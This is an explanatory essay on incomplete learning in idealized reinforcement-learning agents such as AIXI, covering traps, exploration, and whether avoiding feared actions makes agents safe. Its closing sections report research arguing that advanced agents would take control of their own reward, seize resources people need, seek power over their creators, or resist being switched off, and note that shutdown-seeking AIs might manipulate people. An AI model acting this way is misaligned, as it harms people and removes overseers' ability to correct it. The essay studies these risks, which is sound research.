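# Whether incomplete learning makes idealized AI agents safer or more dangerous

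## Why a rational learner may stop experimenting

Incomplete learning occurs when an agent settles on a way of acting without ever finding out whether another would be better. Economists studied it first, in sellers who must guess what their customers will pay. Computer scientists later encountered it when they modeled an ideal learner mathematically and found that it would not, in general, eventually discover the best way to act.

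Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error how to act in an unknown environment. At each time step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does after every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) treats reinforcement learning in its general form, where the environment may be anything from a row of slot machines to the physical universe.

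The agents in this literature begin with a list of hypotheses about the environment and a probability for each. These probabilities are the agent's prior. After each step, the agent updates them using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to what just happened, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The new probabilities are its posterior. If all the hypotheses with nonzero probability give the same probability to an outcome, observing that outcome leaves the agent's probabilities unchanged, so the agent learns nothing from it no matter how often it occurs.

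The agent tries to maximize reward, but later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts 0.9 times as much as the same reward now, a reward two steps away counts 0.81 times as much, and so on. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward the agent expects from following it. Theorists usually rescale this total so that a constant reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1, and a constant reward of 1/2 has a value of 1/2. At a discount factor of 0.9, the next 44 steps carry about 99 per cent of the weight, so a reward at the thousandth step has almost no effect on the value.

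An agent explores when it takes an action partly or wholly for what it will learn, giving up the reward it could have had from an action it already trusts. Simple learners explore by a fixed rule, such as acting at random in a small share of their steps. A Bayes-optimal agent instead always takes the action with the highest value under its current beliefs, counting what it would learn. It compares plans such as "try the unfamiliar action once, keep to it if it gives more reward, and otherwise go back" by working out the reward from each plan under each hypothesis and weighting the results by its posterior. It values information only as a means to later reward. Leike warns against treating such an agent as one that merely exploits what it knows. It does explore, but in a rich enough class of environments it does not explore completely.

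### What counts as incomplete learning

Under this definition, an agent that has tested the alternatives and found them worse has not learned incompletely, and neither has one that will run the missing test later. An agent that stops early has learned incompletely even if it happened to stop at the best action, because it never finds out whether that action is the best.

A Bayes-optimal agent can remain ignorant forever if, by a correct calculation from its own beliefs, the experiment that would have revealed the truth isn't worth running. This can happen even though the agent runs every experiment it expects to be worthwhile, updates its beliefs without error, and has all the computing power it needs. It can happen even if the agent always assigns the truth a probability above zero.

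Economists proved decades ago that a rational learner may stop experimenting before it learns the truth. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who does not know the demand for its goods and must choose among a finite set of prices, and compared the seller to a gambler facing two slot machines with unknown odds. The seller's best policy includes experiments but may still leave the seller partly ignorant, because each experiment has an opportunity cost, as Loginova and Taylor (2006) explain in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, extended the result to a broad class of problems with discounting. They showed that, under general conditions, the agent's beliefs converge in the long run, but not always to the truth. The best policy leads to complete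 learning in some problems, but they also gave a class of examples in which it does not. For slot machines, *Bandit problems with infinitely many arms* reports a 1992 result by Banks and Sundaram that whenever an optimal discounting player chooses a machine, there is a positive chance that the player will choose that machine forever.

Short-sightedness produces similar-looking behavior. In *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) studied a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is true. In one of their examples, a customer facing price p buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p on the steeper curve and 0.8 − 0.3p on the flatter one. The curves cross at a price of 1, where both give a 50% chance of a sale. Sales and refusals at that price therefore give no evidence about which curve is true, so the seller's beliefs never change if it keeps charging 1. That price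 is also wrong in either case, since the most profitable price is about 0.78 on the steeper curve and about 1.33 on the flatter one.

A myopic seller, who sets each price to maximize profit from the next customer alone, can drift towards an uninformative price of this kind and stay there. Far-sighted sellers can get stuck too. Harrison and colleagues recount a 1984 result by McLennan, who found demand curves for which prices may settle at the uninformative level even under the fully far-sighted optimal policy. They call discounting crucial to McLennan's formulation. An agent that valued every future step equally could weigh the reward lost to one more experiment against an endless run of better rewards, while a discounting agent has only a finite gain to weigh against that loss.

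### An agent that stops for good

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example small enough to check by hand. An agent has two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, and the agent knows this. The other action gives either 0 forever, or 0 until some unknown step and 1 from that step on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the first possibility, and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to the rewards of 1 starting at step i, which is 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1 and 1/24 for step 2. The discount factor is 0.9.

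Playing safe for ever has a value of 0.5. Compare the plan of trying the other action once, at step 0, and keeping to it if it pays. With probability 1/4 it pays at once, and the agent then collects 1 at every step, for a value of 1. With probability 3/4 the agent gets nothing at step 0 and 1/2 at every step after that, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. So the plan as a whole is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875.

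That is more than 0.5, so a Bayes-optimal agent will not play safe at every step. Waiting a single step before the trial raises the figure to 0.62, so this plan is not the best one. Cohen and colleagues do not work out the best plan; they only need to show that some exploration is better than none.

Now suppose that the agent tries the other action at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every starting step up to and including 100. The later starting steps had a combined prior probability of only 1/204, against 1/2 for "never". After rescaling, "never" stands at 102/103 and "some day" at 1/103. What would another trial be worth? If "never" is true, it is worth at most 0.45, by the same arithmetic as before. If "some day" is true, no plan can be worth more than 1, and Cohen and colleagues simply grant the full 1, as if the payments had certainly begun. The total comes to at most

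102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455.

Playing safe is worth 0.5. The agent plays safe.

The agent will also choose the safe action at every later step. That action pays 1/2 under all the hypotheses, so taking it leaves the probabilities at 102/103 and 1/103. Waiting makes it more likely that the other action's payments, if they ever come, have started, but the bound already assumes that they have. The comparison therefore still favors the safe action at step 1,000 and at step 1,000,000. If the other action in fact begins to pay at step 150, the agent will keep collecting half of what it could have had and will never observe any evidence of this.

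A failed trial lowers the agent's value by 0.05, and a successful one raises it by at most 0.5, so the agent needs a better than 1 in 11 chance of success to experiment. After a failure at step n, the probability of "some day" is 1/(n+3), so the agent would have stopped even if the failure had come as early as step 9 instead of step 100. A more patient agent keeps experimenting longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, it will experiment at any chance better than 1 in 101, and with 0.999, at any chance better than 1 in 1,001. But for every discount factor below 1, there is a step after which one more failure makes the agent stop for good.

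If the agent's prior matches how such worlds really turn out, then of every 103 agents in its position, 102 have given up on an action that would never have been worthwhile. The other one loses a great deal, but the agent can't tell whether it is that one without another trial. Stopping is therefore right given the agent's prior, but this argument doesn't show that the prior is accurate.

### AIXI, and the actions it never takes

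In the two-action example, somebody chose the hypotheses by hand. AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, instead has a prior that covers every computable environment, meaning every environment whose behaviour, including any random behaviour, a computer program could generate. The prior favours simple environments. If the shortest program that describes an environment is K bits long, the environment gets a weight of 2 to the power −K, so each additional bit halves the weight. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for this prior. It is uncomputable, so nobody can build it, and researchers use it as a model of what a learner could do with unlimited computation.

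AIXI does eventually learn to forecast correctly the rewards its own behaviour will bring. This follows from a theorem that Leike proves for Bayesian agents in general. If the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, then as the agent follows any given policy, the value it expects from that policy converges, with probability 1, to the policy's true value.

The theorem covers only the policy that the agent follows. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions, but generally not the value of counterfactual actions, the ones it does not take. If another policy would earn more but the agent believes it would earn less, the agent has no reason to follow that policy, so it gathers no evidence about it and the belief does not change. In the two-action example, the agent's forecast for the safe action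 is perfect, but its forecast for the other action has not changed since it last tried that action, and more experience of the safe action cannot improve it.

For this reason, AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, as Laurent Orseau showed in 2010. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its value approaches the best attainable from its position in every environment of a class. According to Leike, AIXI relies heavily on its prior at the start, when it has little information, and then explores too little to remove the prior's bias. Leike and Hutter add that this bias persists indefinitely, and that some priors, which they call dogmatic, can keep AIXI following an arbitrary policy because it expects bad consequences from any deviation.

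Small programs that approximate AIXI show the same pattern, with some complications. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, placed such agents in a 10-by-10 maze. An agent lost 1 point for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. One tile looked the same as the empty ones but gave 100 points three times in four. On average over 50 runs, the agents had effectively stopped exploring by about step 150. In a 20-by-20 maze, one agent explored much of it, settled at a poor source of reward in the lower part, and never found the better one in the upper centre.

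These agents planned only six steps ahead, however, while their discount factor of 0.99 gave weight to rewards hundreds of steps away. Some of the early stopping may therefore come from limited computing power rather than incomplete learning in the strict sense. A comparison of two kinds of prior shows more clearly that an agent's initial beliefs strongly affected how long it explored. An agent that was unsure only about where the rewarding tile was became certain as soon as it found one, and stayed there. An agent that was also unsure how many such tiles there were, and how rewarding they were, sometimes left the tile it had found to look for a better one.

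### Traps

A failed trial in the two-action example loses the agent half a unit of reward, once. Some mistakes are worse because they lead into a trap, a situation that an agent can enter but not leave, such as its own destruction. Much of reinforcement learning theory rules out traps by considering only ergodic environments, in which an agent can get from any state to any other and so recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues think this assumption may have misled the field. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he would be able to fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing out on something enormous.

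A small change to the worked example introduces the boy's problem. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 1/3 to the hypothesis that the unfamiliar action leads into a trap, where every later reward is 0. It gives 1/3 each to "never" and "some day", with the latter spread over the starting steps in the same proportions as before. A first trial at any step is now worth at most 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0.45 + 1/3 × 1, or about 0.483. This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries the action and never learns whether the trap exists.

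Asymptotic optimality does not solve this problem, because it compares an agent only with the best it can still achieve from its current position. An agent stuck in a trap, where its actions make no difference, therefore counts as asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, under one assumption about the environment, an asymptotically optimal agent explores so much that it is eventually destroyed or incapacitated. They therefore regard AIXI's decision to stop exploring as reasonable.

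Incomplete learning may make an agent safer, because an agent that never tries what it believes to be catastrophic will not cause the catastrophe by experimenting. But an agent that has stopped experimenting also never corrects its remaining false beliefs about its overseers, other people, or strategies it has not tried, which may make it more dangerous.

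## Why an agent that keeps trying everything is destroyed or disabled

Researchers have designed several agents that avoid incomplete learning by never giving up on an untested possibility. In the long run, these agents act as well as their situation allows, but Cohen and colleagues proved that, under one assumption about the environment, this persistence eventually destroys or incapacitates them.

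### What complete learning guarantees

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined two versions of asymptotic optimality. Both concern the agent's shortfall, the gap between the value of its policy and the best value attainable from its current position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall tends to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall over all the steps so far tends to zero. A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time they take up tends to zero.

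An example from Leike shows how the two differ. One slot machine pays 1 on every pull and another pays nothing. An agent pulls the bad machine at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the good one at all other steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, its shortfall is at least 0.1 at each bad pull, so the shortfall does not tend to zero. But the agent makes only 20 bad pulls in its first million steps, and its average shortfall does tend to zero.

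Under both versions, an agent is judged only by what it can still achieve, so walking into a trap does not count against it. Lattimore and Hutter saw no way to avoid this, because no agent can guarantee that it will do nearly as well as the best policy would have done from the start. Suppose one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 forever, the other to a reward of 0 forever, and nothing indicates which is which. Whichever door the agent opens, there is a possible world in which that door leads to 0 forever. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They still object to a standard that ignores past mistakes, because a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

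AIXI does not meet even the weaker standard, although Hutter had conjectured that it would. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), Orseau proved that it fails under any fixed prior. Leike's version of the proof uses a world with two actions. One gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. The other leads into a corridor that gives no reward for so long that the agent's discounting makes any reward beyond it negligible.

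Suppose that AIXI entered the corridor infinitely often. Its true value on entering would approach zero, and because AIXI learns to forecast the value of its own policy, the value it expects would approach zero too. But AIXI always gives this world at least its prior probability, p, and staying out of the corridor is worth 1/2 there, so AIXI always expects at least p/2 from staying out. Once it expected less than that from entering, it would stay out, because it maximizes expected value. AIXI must therefore eventually stop entering the corridor. It then misses the reward in any world that looks the same up to that point and later makes the corridor worth entering. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

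### Three agents that keep exploring

Thompson sampling, which began as a 1933 method for choosing among slot machines, replaces the Bayes-optimal calculation with random sampling. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a version for general environments. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, using its posterior probabilities, and acts as if that hypothesis were true until the next draw. The time between draws is long enough to cover nearly all the weight that the agent's discounting gives to future rewards.

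In the two-action example, a Bayes-optimal agent gave up for good after failing at step 100. A Thompson agent in the same position still draws the "some day" hypothesis about once in 103 draws. By step 202, half of that probability is on starting steps that have already passed, so about one draw in 206 makes the agent try the unfamiliar action again immediately. Each failure makes the next trial rarer, but the agent never stops trying the action altogether.

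Leike and colleagues proved that a Thompson agent's expected shortfall tends to zero, a property they call asymptotic optimality in mean. Cohen and colleagues list the agent as weakly optimal too, but Leike and colleagues left that question open.

The other two agents explore to gain information. BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter designed, works out which plan would change its posterior the most on average. If the expected change exceeds a threshold, it follows that plan for an extended period. The threshold falls over time, so the agent explores to reduce smaller and smaller uncertainties. BayesExp is weakly optimal if its planning horizon grows more slowly than its age.

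Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent can achieve strong optimality in all computable environments, so an agent that achieves it must act partly at random. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t never stops exploring, even though its exploration rate falls to zero. It explores about 14 times on average in its first million steps. This rule can miss things that appear only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because the agent explores at an average of just two of those steps, even if it runs forever.

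*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) solved this problem with an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers exploratory "expeditions" of every length. The more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take the next step. That probability is capped at 1/2 for one-step expeditions, 1/12 for two-step ones, 1/36 for three-step ones, and so on. Because Inq's prior contains finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, and its exploration rate falls to zero. Inq was the first agent known to be strongly optimal in all computable environments. The proof requires that the agent not become ever more far-sighted as it ages.

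### Why such an agent must try everything

The theorem about destruction assumes No Heaven, which means that no course of action in the true environment brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 repeatedly, as long as it can't get near-maximal rewards forever. The assumption is needed because an agent sure of such rewards would have nothing to gain from testing alternatives. Cohen and colleagues add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq keep trying everything even where the assumption fails.

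The central step is the Try Everything lemma. Suppose an agent that is strongly optimal in every computable environment always has a red button within reach, and presses it exactly seven times in its infinite life.

A second world could behave exactly like the true one until the eighth press, after which every reward is 1. If a program can generate the true world, a slightly longer one that also counts presses can generate this world. If the agent never presses an eighth time, it receives the same observations in both worlds and acts the same way in both. In the second world, however, pressing again would make every later reward 1, so the best attainable value is 1 at every step. Under No Heaven, the agent's own value stays below 1 by a margin that does not vanish. Its shortfall in the second world therefore does not tend to zero, which contradicts the assumption that it is strongly optimal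 in every computable environment. The agent must therefore press an eighth time, and the same argument applies after any number of presses.

The full lemma covers whole plans as well as single actions. If a recognizable situation keeps recurring, a strongly optimal agent will carry out every plan a program could follow, of any length, infinitely often from that situation. A weakly optimal agent will do the same if the situation takes up a lasting share of its time.

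AIXI can stop pressing if it gives the second world too little probability to justify another trial. An asymptotically optimal agent can't stop for that reason, because it has to succeed in every computable world, including far-fetched ones. Leike and colleagues remarked in 2016 that such an agent has to explore all the traps, in case they contain "hidden treasure".

### Destroyed or incapacitated

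Suppose a plan has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried, and the opportunity to try it keeps coming back. By the lemma, the agent keeps trying it. Its chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37 per cent. Its chance of surviving 1,000 is at most about 0.004 per cent, and this falls towards zero as the attempts continue. A smaller risk per attempt only delays the outcome. If the risk is one in a million, the chance of surviving a million attempts is also about 37 per cent.

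The agent can escape destruction only if the opportunities for it stop coming. Under the theorem for strongly optimal agents, any given event therefore either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if no recognizable, recurring situation gives the agent a plan that would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability. The theorem for weakly optimal agents is slightly weaker because it allows opportunities for destruction to keep coming if they become rarer and rarer.

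The theorems also apply to events other than destruction, and the proof does not depend on the definition of destruction. Cohen and colleagues mention that it could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect its observations and rewards.

An agent is called incapacitated here if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. The word would be odd for a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself. But an autopilot or a person normally has the means, and could lose them only by losing a great deal of other capacity. Even a pen is enough for a person to do themselves serious harm, as staff in mental hospitals know.

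The label "disabled" does not fit every case, though. Suppose the first attempt at a plan carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction, and the risk halves with each further attempt. The agent then has about a 98 per cent chance of surviving infinitely many attempts. If this is the only danger, destruction has become inaccessible in the theorem's sense, because the risk eventually falls below any fixed level, yet the agent may be as capable as ever. Cohen and colleagues note that, on a narrow definition, destruction could become inaccessible for esoteric reasons that do not amount to true incapacitation. The theorem rules out an asymptotically optimal agent that survives forever while a real chance of destroying itself keeps recurring, but it does not rule out a world that becomes safe.

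### Worlds without traps

An ergodic environment has no traps, so an agent can try everything there and survive. A looser condition, recoverability, is enough for good long-run performance. It holds if an agent can regain most of the attainable value by switching to the best policy, however badly it has acted. Under this condition and some mild ones on discounting, Leike and colleagues proved that a Thompson agent's average reward approaches the average the best policy would have earned from the start. But recoverability is demanding when the discount factor is constant, at 0.9 for example, because recovery then has to become faster as time goes on.

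Q-learning, a standard method for estimating how good each action is in each state, depends on an assumption of this kind. The proof that its estimates become correct requires the agent to take every action in every state infinitely often. But an agent exploring a maze with traps is likely to get stuck long before that, according to *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (2025). *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) explains that the assumption is attractive because an agent that can recover from every error can ignore risk, try all possible behaviors and make up any loss later.

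Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, measured how ordinary learning programs fare when they can't recover from errors. In one simulation, a robot arm learned to move objects around a table, with nobody to put a fallen object back. As the experimenters moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with an object permanently out of reach rose from 10 to 95 per cent. For learners that started afresh after each episode, the share stayed at zero. It was also zero in an otherwise identical version with a shelf within the arm's reach just below the edge, although objects went over the edge just as often. The permanent losses therefore came from having no way to recover fallen objects, not from the difficulty of the task.

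These programs were not asymptotically optimal agents, and the experimenters deliberately put the hazards close to where the task led. One result also shows that a learner can stop getting caught in a trap. MoReFree, a program that plans with a learned model of its surroundings, got caught while exploring a different task, but its final policy crossed the trap at high speed and never got caught.

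Designers might try to make the world ergodic while an agent learns. Cohen and colleagues compare this to childhood, when parents try to arrange things so that a child can break an arm but not a neck, until the child knows enough to judge which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate. Plaut and colleagues doubt that training in a controlled laboratory would be enough on its own, because a sufficiently general agent will meet new situations once people use it.

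### Whether the guarantee asks too much

The red button argument works only if the second world is one of the environments in which the agent must succeed. An agent that is certain from the start that an eighth press would have the same result as the first seven doesn't need to press again. One might therefore blame the result on requiring success in all computable environments, including those whose laws change overnight.

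No real program can meet that demand. For any deterministic program, Lattimore and Hutter construct a world that computes the program's next action and gives a reward of 1 for any other action. If the program is computable, so is this world, and the program always gets 0 in it although it could get 1. Cohen and colleagues say in their paper on Inq that a simple change extends the argument to programs that act partly at random, at least for strong optimality. The theorem about strongly optimal agents, as stated, therefore covers only agents that nobody can build.

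Narrowing the class weakens the argument but does not remove the danger, because the Heaven or Hell problem needs only two possible worlds. If an agent thinks an action could lead to either a trap or a large reward, and has no safe way to find out which, it must take the risk or remain ignorant. A designer can remove the dilemma by excluding one of the two worlds, but the agent will then never test whether the exclusion was correct.

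Cohen and colleagues say they use the general setting because they want to understand advanced agents in the real world, which is not a small system with a fixed list of fully visible states. A result that held only for such systems might become irrelevant as AI advances. Leike gives another reason to take asymptotic optimality seriously. Of the standards of good performance he examined for general environments, he found it the only one that some agent can meet, that not every agent meets, and that does not depend on a choice of prior. Bayes-optimality, the main alternative, depends on the prior.

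### Infinite time and a finite life

Leike also points out that asymptotic optimality doesn't constrain what an agent does in any finite period. An agent could sit idle for its first trillion steps and still satisfy the definition. For the same reason, the theorems about destruction don't give a time by which it must happen, so an asymptotically optimal agent could be safe for longer than anyone would run it.

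An agent's survival therefore depends heavily on how often it explores. If each exploration carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction, the agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t has about an 87 per cent chance of surviving a million steps. That chance falls to one half only after about 7 × 10^29 steps, which would take some 22 trillion years at a billion steps per second. An agent that explores at every hundredth step faces the same risk 10,000 times in its first million steps and almost certainly does not survive them.

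Cohen and colleagues also ran a small finite-time test of simplified versions of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling in a 10-by-10 maze. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. Although the agents initially considered each cell equally likely to be empty, a wall, a source of reward or a trap, all three explored until they fell into traps. A fourth agent, Mentee, left its exploration to a mentor who knew where the traps were, and it earned more reward than the other three. Traps were unusually common in this maze, so the test does not show how quickly such agents would come to harm in a world where fatal mistakes are rare.

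## The argument that avoiding feared actions makes an agent safe

AIXI can escape the fate of agents that keep trying everything, because it may decide at some point that further exploration is not worth the risk. That suggests an argument for incomplete learning as a safety property. To say that an agent "fears" an action means only that it gives a high probability to a disastrous result. The argument then runs as follows:

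1. The agent chooses its actions only by their expected value under its current beliefs.
2. An action that the agent thinks likely to be catastrophic has a lower expected value than some other action.
3. The agent therefore does not take the feared action, and so its own experience never removes the fear.
4. The actions that would be catastrophic for people are among those the agent fears.

If all of this holds, the agent never takes an action that would be catastrophic for people.

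In an online discussion of the paper on asymptotically optimal agents, a commenter asked its first author, Michael Cohen, why Bayes-optimality was not a sufficient remedy. The paper had called AIXI's behavior reasonable but ended by calling for more theory about the "parenting" of artificial agents. Cohen answered that the simplest form of parenting already involves a Bayes-optimal agent and is meant to help it. Theorists can say little in general about how much such an agent will explore or learn, because that depends on its prior, and almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior. Cohen granted that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning against safety less badly than an asymptotically optimal one, but he saw no reason to think it would get the balance right. If parents can guide an agent towards situations where the trade-off is less severe, designers might as well use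 them.

### How much an expected catastrophe deters

The first premise is true of AIXI by definition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI determines how much to explore only implicitly, by maximizing expected reward. The premise is false of a Thompson agent, because it sometimes samples an improbable hypothesis and acts as if a trap it fears did not exist.

However, AIXI is optimal only on average. No other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, but AIXI can still do badly or perish in a particular environment.

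The second premise is weaker than it looks. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example with two actions. One pays 1 at every step and is safe. The other pays 2, but each time the agent chooses it there is a 50 per cent chance that everything ends before the payment arrives. The steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the safe action is worth 1. An agent that always takes the risky action collects the first payment with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4 and the third with probability 1/8, for a value of

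2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

The agent chooses the safe action, but if the risky action gave a reward above 3, the same agent would accept a 50 per cent chance of destruction at every step.

A likely catastrophe thus lowers an action's value without ruling the action out. When rewards range from 0 to 1, as is usual, an agent guaranteed 1/2 at every step will accept any risk of destruction below 50 per cent if surviving would bring it a reward of 1 at every step. An agent with a lower guaranteed reward will accept a higher risk.

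Delay also weakens the deterrent. With a discount factor of 0.9, a disaster that strikes 100 steps after an action lowers the action's value by less than 0.00003. An immediate gain of 0.00003 would outweigh that loss, so an agent this short-sighted will largely ignore harm that builds up slowly.

### Death as a missing observation

The examples so far treat destruction as a reward of 0 forever, and AIXI's mathematics already contains something like this assumption. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and some programs stop producing observations but keep computing forever. No algorithm can identify all of these programs, so AIXI has to include them among its hypotheses. As a result, the probabilities that AIXI gives to the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. If only two observations are possible, for example, it might give 60 per cent to one and 30 per cent to the other, with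 10 per cent left over.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpreted the missing 10 per cent as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step, after which it would receive no more observations and take no more actions. They proved that a value-maximizing agent behaves exactly as if death were a trap with a reward of 0 at every later step. The agent can therefore take death into account even if none of its hypotheses describes death explicitly.

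Adding the same number to every reward can change what an agent does if the agent can die. Normally it makes no difference, because all the agent's options gain or lose equally. But a dead agent receives no rewards, so the value of being dead stays at 0. Suppose an agent knows that it can stay on a clifftop for a reward of 0.5 per step or jump to certain death. Staying is worth 0.5 and jumping is worth 0, so it stays. If every reward is reduced by 1, so that rewards range from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, staying is worth −0.5 and jumping is still worth 0, so the agent jumps.

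Martin and colleagues proved a general version for agents that know their environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action has positive value, the agent avoids certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it seeks death whenever it can. A designer can prevent this reversal by modeling death as an explicit state and shifting its reward along with the others.

They also tentatively suggested that designers could use the reversal as a tripwire. An agent that wants to die would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. The designers would not have to specify a forbidden condition that a clever agent might get around, but they would have to give the agent a safe way to destroy itself, since a suicidal agent is also a hazard. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) later proposed AIs whose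 only final goal is to be shut down. One objection is that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this problem.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the missing probability represents death. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match an agent's actual chance of dying. A hypothesis may stop producing observations because it has no further predictions to make. On this reading, the missing 10 per cent represents ignorance about what comes next. They examine an agent that assumes the worst possible continuation.

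If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is 0 forever, and the agent values its plans just as before. But in the example with rewards of 1 and 2, the worst continuation gives 1 at every later step, which raises the value of always taking the risky action from 2/3 to 4/3. Playing safe is worth only 1, so the agent now takes the risk. Adding a constant to every reward no longer changes the agent's choices, because the worst continuation shifts too. Wyeth and Hutter's analysis makes it doubtful that AIXI's aversion to death, which the safety argument needs, reflects any knowledge of what would kill it, though they do not claim that assuming the worst is the right response to ignorance.

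### When fear lasts and when it fades

The third premise says that an agent's own experience never removes its fear of an action it avoids. Martin and colleagues give a case where this is true. One action is always safe, and the other takes the agent over a cliff and kills it. AIXI never jumps, so it never observes anything that would distinguish the real world from one without the danger. It becomes certain that it will survive if it keeps taking the safe action, but it can go on believing indefinitely that jumping would kill it.

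The premise can fail if the agent can safely test its belief. An agent that fears falling can drop a stone, if its hypotheses connect what happens to a falling stone with what would happen to a falling agent. Another reader of Cohen's paper noted that people often explore this way, for instance when they try an unfamiliar food without knowing whether they will like it, but with good reason to think it won't poison them. Such evidence can safely remove a false fear, but it can also remove a justified one if the agent is wrong about how the test relates to the feared action.

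Fear also fades when the agent takes a risk and survives. Suppose an agent starts with two equally probable hypotheses, identical except that one predicts a 1 per cent risk of death at every step and the other predicts none. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.99. Its probability falls to about 27 per cent after 100 steps and below 1 per cent after 500, although if it is true, each further step still carries a 1 per cent risk of death.

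Only the agent's own death would be evidence that its environment is dangerous, and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues proved that the probability AIXI gives to the true, risky environment can only fall relative to the probability it gives to a risk-free counterpart. With AIXI's own prior, the chance of death it expects as it follows its actual course tends to zero, whatever the true chance. As AIXI survives more risk, it becomes more confident that it is safe, and its behavior can depart further from that of an agent that knows the danger.

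This updating is correct. If the starting probabilities are accurate, more than 99 per cent of the agents still alive after 500 steps are in the safe world. But the updating still limits the safety argument, which works best for an action so frightening that the agent never takes it. When a small risk seems worth taking, the agent can come to fear it less by repeatedly taking it and surviving. If the agent's hypotheses connect small risks with larger ones, the larger ones will start to look safer too.

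### A catastrophe for the agent and a catastrophe for people

The fourth premise connects the agent's fears to human safety, but nothing in the definition of a Bayes-optimal agent supports it. Such an agent considers only reward, so a catastrophe for the agent is a long run of low reward. People can suffer a catastrophe while the agent's reward stays high.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, describe how an agent's goal can differ from what people want. Suppose people send an agent a large reward when something about the world satisfies them, and leave it to work out what that was. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them. No observation can refute this, so the agent has a reason to take control of its own reward. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious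 danger to humans*, the researchers conclude that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave them none for growing food.

That would be a disaster for people but could be close to the best possible outcome for the agent, so its fear of low reward would give it no reason to avoid it. Wyeth and Hutter likewise say that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it.

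In Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, the prediction that everyone would die rests on six assumptions and concerns an agent capable of taking over the world. Cohen does not expect an AI of human ability to pose such a threat, except by helping to create more advanced AIs. The essay also answers critics who doubt that advanced reinforcement learners would try to maximize reward, since a program rewarded for winning at chess might simply be trying to win at chess. Cohen replies that an agent given one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each, could succeed only by investigating what produces the reward. This dispute matters for trained programs but not for AIXI, which maximizes reward by definition.

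An agent may also avoid things that people don't consider harmful. If it receives no reward after people switch it off, being switched off is as bad for it as jumping off the cliff, though for people it may be a routine precaution. The aversion that keeps the agent away from the cliff therefore gives it a reason to resist its overseers.

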